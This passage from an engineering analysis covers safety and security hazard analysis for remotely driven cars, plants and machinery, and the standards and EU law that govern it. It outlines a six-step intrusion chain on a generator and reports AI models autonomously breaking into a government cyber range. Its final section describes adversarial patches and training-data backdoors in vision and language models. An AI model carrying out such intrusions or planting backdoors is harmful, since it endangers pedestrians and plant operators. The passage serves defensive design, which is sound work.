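Blokland and Reniers distrust past frequencies because attackers keep inventing new tactics. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil industry has new risk factor* gives a further reason: statistics assume that all the possible outcomes are known. Brown and Cox show that even a long and accurate record can mislead. They invent a history of two types of attack, carried out by elite and ordinary attackers:

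| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups of attackers. Type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who has only that row would strengthen the defences against type A. If that pushes the elite attackers towards type B, their success rate nearly doubles.

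Attack rates can also change suddenly. Before Valasek and Miller hacked the Jeep, a count of remote attacks on such cars would have been zero. Afterwards, every similar car was exposed at once. Wear can also affect a whole production batch, but the worn parts do not all fail on a day that someone has chosen.

### The replies to Cox

Barry Ezell, who with colleagues had defended using probabilities to assess terrorism risk, replied to Brown and Cox in a letter. His main objections, as quoted in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), were that intelligence analysts do take account of what terrorists know, and that "simple toy examples" do not prove that the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

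They are right about the logic, but their counterexample shows only that the formula can mislead. Its figures are invented, so it can't show how often this happens in practice. They also cite evidence that experts forecast badly, including a 2005 book by Philip Tetlock on political judgement. In an evaluation they cite of a US military system for predicting crises, a crude model came close to the required 80% accuracy by relying on what had happened before. It would have missed every new outbreak of conflict. This is good reason to distrust experts' probabilities for wars, and some reason to distrust them for sabotage.

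Cox's alternative also needs assumptions about the attacker. In the version quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. This suits an opponent who plans carefully and has a known goal, but it is harder to apply to someone with a grudge, like Vitek Boden at Maroochy.

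Engineers who extend hazard analyses mostly avoid the dispute by not assigning probabilities to attacks. Steiner used a separate likelihood level for them, and SAHARA rates resources and know-how instead. Three substitutes for probability have become common outside research projects.

### Rating how hard the attack is

ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, rates attack feasibility, which is how easily someone could carry out an attack. One method it allows is to add up scores for five factors, where a higher sum means a harder attack. On the standard's example scale, a sum of up to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

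For the technician's hidden device in the remotely driven car, the scores might look like this before and after somebody publishes instructions for building one:

| Factor | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
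| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Sum | 21 | 7 |
| Feasibility | Low | High |

The team then looks up the risk value in a matrix of feasibility and impact. The safety impact follows the severity classes of ISO 26262, so this method, too, has no class above S3 for an attack on a whole fleet.

Feasibility has an advantage over probability because engineers can examine most of the factors without guessing at anyone's motives. There is also some evidence that they can predict how difficult an attack will be. *HVA_CPS proposal* (Jamieson, 2023) describes a study in which researchers modelled six computer systems from a cyber defence exercise and calculated how long each would take to break into. The predictions correlated significantly with the participants' actual times. However, six systems is a small sample, and the participants had already agreed to attack, so the study doesn't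 show how likely an attack is.

Outside an exercise, an easy attack is not necessarily likely, and a difficult one may still happen. Anyone can drop a stone from a motorway bridge, but very few people do. Stuxnet needed rare expertise, secret knowledge of the plant and a great deal of preparation, so its feasibility on this scale would have been very low. It still happened because someone had enough resources and motivation to carry it out.

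The sum also mixes the effort of developing an attack with the effort of repeating it. An attack that takes six months to develop gets 17 points for time alone, which makes it look unattractive. But if it works over the mobile network, as the attack on the Jeep did, the attacker spends those six months only once. A team could rate development and repetition separately, and note how many cars one attempt can reach.

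### Choosing an attacker the design must withstand

Nuclear regulators instead describe the attackers a plant must be able to withstand, in what is known as the design basis threat. The description covers details such as the attackers' numbers, weapons and skills, and whether they have help from an insider. Regulators keep much of this detail secret. The plant's operator has to show that its defences would hold against these attackers, but does not have to estimate how often such an attack will happen.

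Something similar is possible for control systems. Jamieson cites a published scale with seven levels of attacker sophistication and a scheme that describes six kinds of attacker by 29 attributes. The team can then report the least sophisticated attacker who could cause a given harm. To identify that attacker, Jamieson's method starts from control actions that would lead to a hazard. A program then searches a model of the system for sequences of attack steps that could produce those actions.

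The paper's example is a power station generator. Connecting a generator to the grid while the two are out of step sends large currents through its windings and twists its shaft. In a 2007 test known as Aurora, engineers did this repeatedly to a 28-tonne generator and destroyed it within a minute. Normally a protection relay would detect the current and disconnect the generator in time. Jamieson describes six steps that defeat both the control and the protection:

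1. The attacker breaks into a web application that faces the internet.
2. From there, the attacker connects to a server between the office network and the plant network.
3. A configuration mistake on that server opens the way to a workstation for managing operations.
4. Login details obtained there give access to the engineers' workstation.
5. The attacker raises the current at which the relay disconnects the generator.
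6. The attacker reprograms the synchroniser to connect the generator out of step.

If the chosen attacker can complete all six steps, the design fails. A designer can dispute the result by pointing to a particular step, which is much easier than disputing a probability of one in ten thousand.

The method's weakness is that nobody has to consider an attacker stronger than the chosen one. If the chosen attacker is a group of five intruders, a design that barely withstands five passes, even if six would defeat it. Somebody also has to choose the attacker, and the companies that pay for the defences would prefer a weak one. The method gives little help with priorities either. If the chosen attacker can succeed in ten ways, the analysis produces ten failures with no ranking.

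Equipment failures complicate the rating further. Suppose the plant can withstand an attack when everything works, but not while the protection relay is out for repair. The team then has to decide whether the attacker can strike during the repair. For an outsider this may be a rare coincidence, but an insider can read the maintenance schedule and time the attack to match.

### Assuming the attack succeeds

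An analyst can also leave the attacker out, assume that every attack succeeds and rank attacks by damage alone. This amounts to setting the first two terms to 1 in the formula that Cox criticised. Idaho National Laboratory developed a similar method for critical infrastructure, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Brown and Cox favour something close to this for infrastructure, and point to US military analysts who study how operators would respond to the worst attacks an adversary is capable of.

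For the company with 500 remote cars, this approach ranks a doctored update that disables braking in all of them above a hidden device in one car, a difference that the accelerator's rating could not show.

Ranking attacks by severity alone ignores how likely they are. An attack through an unlocked diagnostic port and an elaborate plot by a foreign intelligence service would rank equally if each could kill a pedestrian. Worse, a very unlikely attack can rank above a much more pressing one. Suppose one attack could kill 50 people and has a one in a million chance of happening each year, while another could kill one person and has a one in ten chance. The expected deaths are 0.00005 and 0.1 a year. Even if the first probability were a thousand times too low, preventing the second attack would still be the better use of money. A rough probability can therefore be good enough when the gap is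 this wide, though it may not be for closer decisions.

*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* makes the same complaint about US homeland security spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The added spending totalled more than a trillion dollars over a decade. The paper accuses officials of "probability neglect" for concentrating on worst cases. It calculates that the added measures would have had to stop 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year to justify their cost.

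The approaches work better together. A team could rank hazards by consequence, test the worst against a fixed attacker and use feasibility to decide which of the remaining attacks to deal with first. Jamieson's method already combines the first two, since it begins with the hazard and then looks for an attacker who could cause it. Combining the approaches still requires judgement at every stage, but an error in one rating would affect the result less.

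### Ratings go out of date

A feasibility rating describes what attackers can do when the team writes it, but the car may stay on the road for fifteen years after that. In that time the rating can become outdated, for example because someone publishes instructions for an attack or because AI systems become able to carry it out.

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two AI models had broken into its best-secured simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

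The faster model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. Feasibility ratings assume that a hard attack takes an expert weeks, so a result like this affects both the time and expertise factors. The ratings for the hidden device sum to 21 before anyone has published instructions. If an AI system could supply the expertise and cut the preparation to a day, time would fall from 4 to 0 and expertise from 6 to 0. The sum would drop to 11, and feasibility would go from low to high with no change to the car. The window of opportunity would stay at 4, because someone would still need access to the car to hide the device.

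A company network is also a different target from a brake controller or a chemical plant. The institute has a simulated industrial control system too. A model completed that simulation for the first time earlier in 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

Real attackers so far seem to use AI mainly to work faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The centre found that AI had increased the attackers' speed and scale and reduced their costs, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. This is somewhat reassuring for a system with few known weaknesses, but less so for one whose low risk rating depends on the attacker needing a lot of time.

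The pace makes it hard to allow for future progress in advance. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of security tasks leading models could reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, the institute had put the doubling time at 8 months. Over the three years it might take to develop a car, tasks would become about 23 times longer at the slower rate and about 200 times longer at the faster one. Either trend could stop, but a safety margin based on the slower rate would be far too small for the faster one.

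A fixed description of the attacker also goes out of date, but it is easier to update. If the regulator decides that an ordinary criminal now has an expert's skills, it can change one description, and every operator has to test its design against the new one. With feasibility ratings, a company has to find every row that relied on scarce expertise or long preparation, which is practical only if the team recorded the five scores rather than just the word "low". A ranking by consequence does not change when attackers get better, because it already assumes that they succeed.

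## Which safeguards follow, and what do standards and law require?

A rating determines how much effort a hazard deserves, but not what kind of safeguard will work. Safety standards contain measures against broken parts and honest mistakes, and security standards contain those against intruders. A team that includes malicious intent in its hazard analysis needs both kinds of measures and has to decide where to use each.

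### Sorting hazards by origin

Hänninen and colleagues want teams to record how they found each hazard mainly because the origin helps them choose a suitable safeguard:

| How the team found the hazard | Where to look for the safeguard |
|---|---|
| From a safety view alone (failures, foreseeable misuse) | A safety standard |
| From a security view, with an effect on safety | A safety standard, a security standard or both |
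| From the extended analysis, which covers safety and security | A safety standard, a security standard or both |

In all three cases, a company that wants its product certified must follow the safety standard's development steps, even when the safeguard comes from a security standard. For example, a cryptographic code that protects the remotely driven car's "link alive" signal is a security measure. But the braking function depends on it and needs ASIL D, so the team has to specify, review and test the code's software as rigorously as ASIL D requires.

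The security standard also specifies levels, and Hänninen and colleagues write that teams have to translate the required rigour from one kind of standard to the other. They don't explain how. Matching the numbers would be the obvious way, since IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, has four security levels just as IEC 61508 has four SILs. Malm, Ahonen and Välisalo (2018), in *Risk assessment of machinery system with respect to safety and cyber-security*, list them:

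| Security level | Protects against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial control systems and moderate motivation |
| 4 | The same, but with extended resources and high motivation |

A SIL limits how often a function may fail, whereas a security level describes the attacker it should withstand. The two can differ widely for the same function. A shutdown function might need only SIL 1 because the process rarely gets out of control, but security level 3 if an attacker could force the process out of control at any time.

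The sorting has a weakness of its own. It records how the team found a hazard, but a safeguard has to match the causes. An ordinary analysis would find that the remote car might not brake for a person, so this hazard belongs in the first row, and the team would look for a remedy only in the safety standard. It might choose a second link monitor, which the technician's hidden device would fool along with the first. Attackers mostly add causes to hazards that are already on the list, so this mistake could be common. Sorting the causes would avoid it:

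| Cause of the car not braking | Origin | Possible safeguard | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer fault in the link monitor | Failure | A second monitor with its own timer | ISO 26262 |
| Hidden device fakes "link alive" | Attack | A cryptographic code on the signal | ISO/SAE 21434 for the threat, ISO 26262 for the development |
| Brakes are in workshop mode | Either a mechanic's mistake or an attack | Brakes that leave this mode whenever the wheels turn | Both |

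### Safeguards that an attacker can and can't reach

*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a chapter on the security clauses of two safety standards, uses a chemical reactor as its example. The reaction gives off heat, so too much inflow can make the reactor dangerously hot. An electronic safety function reads the temperature, shuts off the inflow and opens vents. An intruder in the control system could suppress the sensor readings, or change the program so that it takes only some of these actions.

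A mechanical relief valve works differently. A spring holds it shut until the pressure in the reactor pushes it open. It has no program and receives no commands, so nobody can close it over a network. Someone standing next to it could still jam it, which puts it in a different position from the electronic safeguards:

| Safeguard | Can someone defeat it over a network? | Can someone defeat it by hand? |
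|---|---|---|
| Shutdown program in a safety controller | Yes, as the Triton attackers could have done | Yes |
| Speed limit set in software | Yes, if the car accepts remote updates or settings | Yes |
| Mechanical relief valve | No | Yes |
| Mechanical speed limiter | No | Yes |
| One-way data link | No | Yes |

The last row refers to what engineers call a data diode, typically a glass fibre with a laser at one end and a light detector at the other, so data can physically travel in only one direction. A plant can use one to send readings to the company's office without giving anyone on the office network a way back in. It can't protect the remote car's command link, because that link has to carry commands into the car.

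Even a safeguard that an attacker can't reach may be too weak for an attack. Engineers commonly size a relief valve for the worst single failure, because two independent failures rarely happen at once. Suppose a reactor has three inlet valves, each of which would produce 2 kg of vapour per second if it stuck open. A relief valve that can release 3 kg per second is more than enough for one stuck inlet. An attacker who opens all three inlets produces 6 kg per second, twice what the relief valve can release.

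An attacker can also make a safeguard act much more often than its designers expected. The chapter on the two standards imagines a reactor that overheats once a year in normal use and every day under malicious interference, which could wear out the reactor early and invalidate its safety analysis. The effect on the relief valve is easy to calculate. If it fails to open once in 100 demands, one demand a year leads to a failure about once a century:

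$$1 \times 0.01 = 0.01 \text{ failures a year}$$

Daily demands lead to one about every 100 days:

$$365 \times 0.01 = 3.65 \text{ failures a year}$$

The team therefore has to recalculate mechanical safeguards with an attacker in mind. This is still worth doing, because the result doesn't become outdated when somebody publishes a new software vulnerability. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), also indirectly favours such safeguards, because it requires manufacturers to first eliminate hazards or minimise risks through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks.

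### A door that kept the captain out

Some safety measures conflict with security measures. On 24 March 2015, Germanwings Flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. According to the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the captain left the cockpit shortly after the aircraft reached cruising altitude. About half a minute later, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. During the ten-minute descent, the cockpit recorder picked up a request for entry, knocking and finally violent blows on the door.

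After the attacks of 11 September 2001, aviation authorities required cockpit doors that withstand forced entry. In case the pilots fall unconscious, cabin crew can enter an emergency code that unlocks the door after a short delay if nobody in the cockpit reacts. But a hijacker might force someone to reveal the code, so a pilot can refuse entry with a switch that also disables the keypad for several minutes.

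This lock design suits the situation its designers had in mind, but it relies on the person in the cockpit wanting to land safely. It works on the assumption that when someone inside refuses entry, the threat is outside. An extended system definition would include the possibility that a pilot wants to crash the plane, but it wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because a lock that lets the cabin crew overrule any pilot would also let in a hijacker who had the code.

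The BEA concluded that the doors' security requirements had made it impossible to enter the cockpit in time. Its recommendations concentrated on pilots' medical fitness and mental health, and didn't include a different lock. Within days of the crash, the European aviation safety agency had already recommended that at least two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. In 2016 it let airlines decide whether to require this, based on their own risk assessments. A second person can open the door, but the rule also gives more people access to the cockpit. Choosing between these arrangements means judging which kind of attacker is more likely. Analysts can use a hazard analysis to set out that choice clearly, but not to settle it.

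### Emergency access against logins

Passwords create a similar conflict. An operator who has to log in before stopping a machine may stop it too late, but without a login, anyone who reaches the controls can operate the machine. The Machinery Regulation requires the emergency stop function to be "available and operational at all times", so a manufacturer can't require a login for it. But it lets manufacturers restrict certain functions to certain categories of operator, which they could do with a password.

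IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, also separates the two kinds of access. It requires access protection for the tools that change or bypass a safety system, and recommends that a bypass leave alarms and manual shutdown working. A designer can turn this into a rule that anybody may stop the machine, but only people who have logged in may restart it, change its settings or switch off a safeguard. The rule works for a packaging machine but not for an aircraft in flight, which has no stop button that would be safe for everyone to use.

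Maintenance staff also need access, and the Regulation requires automated machinery to have a connection for fault-finding equipment, so a security engineer usually can't remove the diagnostic port altogether. The Regulation also requires that connecting another device not lead to a hazardous situation. A manufacturer could satisfy both requirements with a port that only sends data while the machine is moving and accepts commands only when it has stopped.

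### Software patches against re-certification

Security engineers want to install a patch as soon as somebody finds a vulnerability, but safety engineers want to keep the version they tested. Malm and colleagues say this is because the manufacturer mostly deals with safety risks once, before delivering the machine, while several companies may have to deal with security risks at any point in its life.

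The European Union has reduced the legal side of this conflict. A change to a machine requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the law, only if the change is "substantial". The Regulation's introductory recitals set out when that is the case:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
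- It makes significant new protective measures necessary.

Under the recitals, the manufacturer's original risk assessment should also cover the software updates the manufacturer foresees at the time. A manufacturer that plans for security patches from the start should therefore rarely need a new risk assessment to issue them.

A patch that fixes a vulnerability can still make the system less safe. If a corrected communication library takes 0.2 seconds longer to process a braking command, a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres further before it starts to brake. Engineers have to test for such effects before they release the patch, and the vulnerability stays open while they do. Designers can shorten this wait by running the network-facing software and the safety function on separate computers. They can then patch the network-facing software often and the safety function rarely, as long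 as the safety function stays safe whatever the other computer sends it.

### A safe state that anyone can trigger

A safeguard that stops a machine also gives an attacker a way to stop it. If the remote car stops when it loses its link, an attacker can stop it by jamming the link. According to a note in IEC 61508, which covers accidental hazards, the hazard analysis should consider whether a safety function creates a new hazard when it acts, including when it acts without a reason. If it does, the design may need another safety function.

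Security measures can make this problem worse. A planned European standard, EN 50742, is meant to help manufacturers meet the Machinery Regulation's security requirements. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, a machine must go into a safe state as soon as its safety control system detects an irregularity in its data. A cryptographic check can keep an attacker from forging messages to steer the machine, but the attacker may still be able to stop it by corrupting a valid message. Stopping is clearly better than being steered by an attacker for a packaging machine, but not necessarily for a remotely driven car in fast traffic.

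The car could tolerate a few bad messages before it reacts. If commands arrive every 20 milliseconds, ignoring five bad ones in a row delays the reaction by 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres. This would prevent an emergency stop after a brief disturbance, but someone with a jammer can spoil every message for as long as they like. In that case the car still needs a gentler fallback than an emergency stop, as it does when the link drops by accident.

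### How the standards divide the work

IEC 61508 has mentioned attackers since its 2010 edition. The team must determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If such action is foreseeable, the team *should* carry out a security threats analysis and, if that identifies threats, analyse the vulnerabilities. Because "should" marks a recommendation in a standard, a company could be obliged to list sabotage as a cause but only advised to investigate it further.

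*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* concludes that neither standard's clauses are sufficient. It compares the clauses with weaknesses that the research institute Chatham House reported at nuclear plants in 2015, such as staff charging phones from USB ports in the control room, unchanged factory passwords and undocumented internet connections. In one case from 1992, malware spread from a maintenance contractor's computer to a control system through a carefully built private connection.

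IEC 61511 is stricter than its parent standard, IEC 61508. It requires a security risk assessment of the plant's safety system and a design that withstands the risks found. But the chapter criticizes it for not specifying who should have access to the system. A plant might give access to its security guards, who can watch each other on patrol. At a keyboard, though, a guard standing next to a colleague can't necessarily see what the colleague is typing.

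IEC 61508's third edition will not change this division much. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of its first part, requires teams to consider malevolent acts during the hazard and risk analysis, across all relevant phases of the system's life. It leaves out the precautions that might prevent such acts and refers readers to IEC 62443 for them. The draft also calls it "essential" to take measures against any foreseeable security risk that a security assessment has found. The summary of the final text omits that sentence, perhaps only because the summary is shorter.

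Voting on this part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), which did not give the result and still listed the edition as in development. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027. That would be about 17 years after the previous edition, compared with the ten years that Hänninen and colleagues call usual. Attackers' methods can change many times in such a period, which is a good reason not to put detailed countermeasures in a safety standard.

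The car industry uses ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, for attacks. Hänninen and colleagues complain that ISO 26262 doesn't mention security, which was true of its first edition. The 2018 edition requires companies to maintain communication between their safety and cybersecurity staff, and includes an annex with advice on how the two can work together. It doesn't require companies to include attacks in a HARA. UN Regulation No. 155 requires car makers to have an approved cybersecurity management system before they can sell new models in the EU and many other countries.

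For industrial systems, the IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), known as IEC TR 63069, explains how to use IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It treats the safety and security risk assessments as two parts of a higher-level assessment, and adds a trade-off analysis for conflicts between them. It's a technical report, so companies don't have to follow its guidance. Part of it covers vocabulary, since people in the two fields use some of the same terms with different meanings, including "safety" and "security".

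### Should the two analyses stay separate?

Malm and colleagues make a good case for assessing a machine's safety and security risks separately. They considered merging the two assessments but concluded that the result would have too many aspects to handle and "only few mutual effects" to justify the effort. They recommend that any security finding that could affect safety go into the safety assessment, and that the team check the remedy using the safety process.

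Two of the differences they describe strengthen the case for separate documents. A safety assessment stays valid for a fairly long time, while engineers should reassess security risks after every change to software or hardware. In a combined document, each security update would reopen the safety analysis. Safety information is also meant for the people who use the machine, whereas manufacturers keep security findings confidential. A combined document would either reveal weaknesses to attackers or hide hazards from the people exposed to them.

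The handover is difficult because the security team has to recognise which of its findings affect safety. Malm and colleagues concede that, without a systematic approach, it can be hard to rule out a safety effect for a particular finding. For example, a forged status message on a car's internal network may look trivial to someone who doesn't know that the link monitor relies on it. Hänninen and colleagues also warn that a product can pass its safety certification even though an attacker could still cause an accident. They blame the lack of rules for what lies between the two teams' work rather than the work itself, since both teams may have done what their standards require.

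The OPC Foundation, an industry body, has a standard for sending safety messages between machines that deals only with functional safety and makes protection against attacks a condition of use. Compliance tests leave out security on the assumption that the underlying mechanisms already provide enough. The standard also requires a threat and risk analysis of the finished application, which is reasonable because its writers can't know where it will be used. But the system is protected only if the company that builds the application does this analysis.

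Separate documents seem better, provided the safety and security teams share information in both directions. Malm and colleagues' rule covers only findings that go from security to safety. The security team also needs the hazard list to see which signals and settings keep people safe, and the safety team needs to know which safeguards an attacker can reach. These exchanges are most of what the extended analysis adds, and they don't require a combined risk table.

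### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, makes some of this advice law for machines sold in the EU. It covers industrial machinery such as robots and cranes but not cars with EU type approval, so the remotely driven car would fall under other rules. The two relevant points are in Annex III, which lists the essential health and safety requirements.

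Point 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", contains these requirements:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or through a remote device that communicates with it, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption".
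- Hardware that transmits signals or data needs the same protection if it is relevant for connecting to or accessing such software.
- The machine must identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and provide this information at all times in an easily accessible form.
- The machine must collect evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate intervention in the software or in the hardware just described, and of any change to the software or its configuration.

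Point 1.2.1 requires control systems to prevent hazardous situations from arising. Under item (a), they must withstand, "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", operating stresses and outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Item (f) requires a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the machine goes on sale or into service. The log must remain available for five years after each upload, and its only purpose is to show an authority that the machine complies.

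Such evidence could have helped at the smaller Polish heating plant, but staff reset the controllers, which erased their logs. Neither point explicitly requires the evidence to survive a reset. The contents of CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of EN 50742, include requirements for how long to store this evidence and how to protect it.

The wording doesn't fully cover insiders. Point 1.2.1 mentions third parties, but neither it nor point 1.1.9 specifies whether they include the machine owner's staff. Point 1.1.9 covers intentional corruption by anyone, but a crane operator who deliberately drops a load using the ordinary controls hasn't corrupted any software or data. The Regulation's recitals limit the manufacturer's duty to proportionate measures that protect the product's safety, so manufacturers don't have to protect trade secrets or keep production running.

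The two points prescribe results and don't mention an extended hazard analysis, but in practice a manufacturer will need something close to one. The manufacturer can't show that a control system withstands foreseeable malicious attempts unless someone has tried to identify them and worked out which could lead to a hazardous situation.

### The supporting standard, EN 50742

Words such as "adequately" and "reasonably foreseeable" leave manufacturers to guess how much protection is enough. According to CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, EN 50742 is meant to clarify this for point 1.1.9 and for items (a) and (f) of point 1.2.1. National members could comment on the draft until 27 February 2026. By 5 October 2026, the final draft was in its formal vote, according to IBF Solutions, and the standard had not been published. The Regulation applies from January 2027 even if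 the standard isn't ready.

Manufacturers will have two ways to use the standard. Approach A is for companies that don't work with IEC 62443. They identify the critical software, communication and interfaces, analyse the threats to them and give each safety function a safety-related security level. These levels run from 0, for completely isolated networks, to 3, for functions that someone is highly likely to attack. Approach B lets companies that already follow IEC 62443 keep using it. The standard's examples include a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane, which people can access in very different ways.

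The draft's introduction states that "vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards" and that nobody can predict the probability of someone exploiting one. Researchers still debate both claims. The first agrees with Leveson, but the standard only protects existing safety functions, so it relies on the manufacturer's ordinary risk assessment having found every hazard. Hazards that involve many machines at once would be easy to miss, since the manufacturer assesses one machine and the draft excludes external systems and services.

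For the second statement, the draft still has to separate serious threats from minor ones. IBF Solutions describes a table that combines the machine's exposure, the attacker's capabilities and the available time window into an "attack potential". This rating is similar to the feasibility ratings that car makers use.

A manufacturer of connected machinery must also follow the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), and its first supporting standard followed on 18 November. Most of its other duties apply from December 2027, including a duty to fix vulnerabilities without delay. From then on, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a machine's safety software will have to correct it quickly to comply with the Act, while making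 sure that the corrected machine is still safe under the other law.

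## What changes when the system contains machine learning?

Engineers write down what a link monitor or a relief valve has to do, and the part fails when it stops doing that. They build a learned component from examples, such as thousands of street images in which people have marked every pedestrian. A training program adjusts a very large set of numbers until the component's answers match the marks. The result, called a model, may find pedestrians well, but nobody has written a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so the model can miss one while working exactly as built.

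Suppose the remotely driven car gets a camera system with such a model, so that it can brake for people by itself when the radio link drops. But an attacker can now also keep it from braking by changing what the camera sees or the examples from which the model learned.

### Crafted inputs

An attacker can make a vision model misread a scene without any failure in the camera, computer or software. One way is to search for a pattern that the model misreads, print it and put it where the camera will see it. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys such attacks. Researchers have printed patches that hide pedestrians from a detector, designed patches for signs that take effect only in a car's headlights at night, and used a mirror to throw sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign so that a model read it as 80 km/h.

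A hazard analysis that leaves out malicious intent can still include "the model misses a pedestrian", because ISO 21448 covers performance limits. But the likelihood is hard to estimate. Suppose tests on ordinary streets show that the model misses one pedestrian in 10,000. That rate comes from people who didn't choose their clothes to avoid detection, so it doesn't apply to someone who has tested a hundred clothing patterns at home and wears the one that the model misses.

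Even so, an attack that works on a model may not work on a car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to prevent traffic signs from being detected, and drove four recent cars past the altered signs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 52% against models the attacker had not seen. On the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car never worked. The other two each worked on all three tries, both against the same car's stop-sign detection.

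Wang and colleagues think one reason may be that three of the four cars remember a sign until they have passed it. A sticker that hides a sign then has to fool the model every time it looks, whereas a fake sign has to fool it only once. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent looks,

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = p^n \qquad P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

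With $p = 0.5$ and ten looks, the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. A designer who tested only the model would rate the two attacks as equal.

The memory can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the one car without it resisted every sticker and the car that two stickers fooled has it. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign. At 25 mph that would take less than five seconds, so a sticker would not have to work for as long.

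### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act before the car is built, by adding altered examples to the training data. In a backdoor attack, these examples train the model to behave normally except when a particular trigger appears in the input. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes such an attack on models that label every pixel of a street scene. The attacker changes a small share of the images and labels, without access to the model or the training process. The trained model can then erase pedestrians or vehicles from its output whenever the trigger, which can be a printed sticker, is in view.

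Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) points out that a model with a backdoor performs as well as before on clean test images. Testing on more clean images would not help, because none of them contains the trigger that activates the backdoor.

An attacker may need to alter only a tiny share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 altered documents were enough to compromise language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In a collection of 10 million documents, 250 is 0.0025%, so a rule that tolerates 0.1% of bad data would not prevent this attack. The number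 for a camera model could be quite different.

Several safeguards from earlier in the analysis don't protect against a backdoor in the manufacturer's own model. A cryptographic code on software updates confirms only that the model came from the manufacturer. A second camera doesn't help if it uses the same model. Even two different models may share the backdoor if they learned from the same images, which makes the training data a common cause of failure.

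ISO/PAS 8800, an ISO specification for AI in road vehicles, includes a safety analysis of the dataset to find insufficiencies, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). Having too few images taken at night is presumably one such insufficiency. A dataset with plenty of night images may still be poisoned, so the team also has to ask who could have altered the images.

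### An extended definition for the camera system

Both kinds of attack belong in the system definition, before the team looks for hazards. Gupta and Passerone divide the places where someone can attack a vehicle's vision system into data, models and inputs, and consider attackers with physical, remote or privileged access at every stage from design to use. For the remote car's camera system, the two definitions might look like this:

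| Part of the definition | Narrow | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Detect people, vehicles and signs, and report them to the braking system | The same |
| Boundary | Camera, computer, trained model | Also the collection and labelling of images, the training computers and any model bought from a supplier |
| People | Drivers and pedestrians | Also someone who prints a sticker, a dishonest labeller and an intruder in the image store |
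| Interfaces | Lens, connection to the brakes | Also everything in view of the lens, the training and test images, and model updates |
| Environment | Rain, dirt, low sun | Also printed patterns, mirrors and misleading displays |
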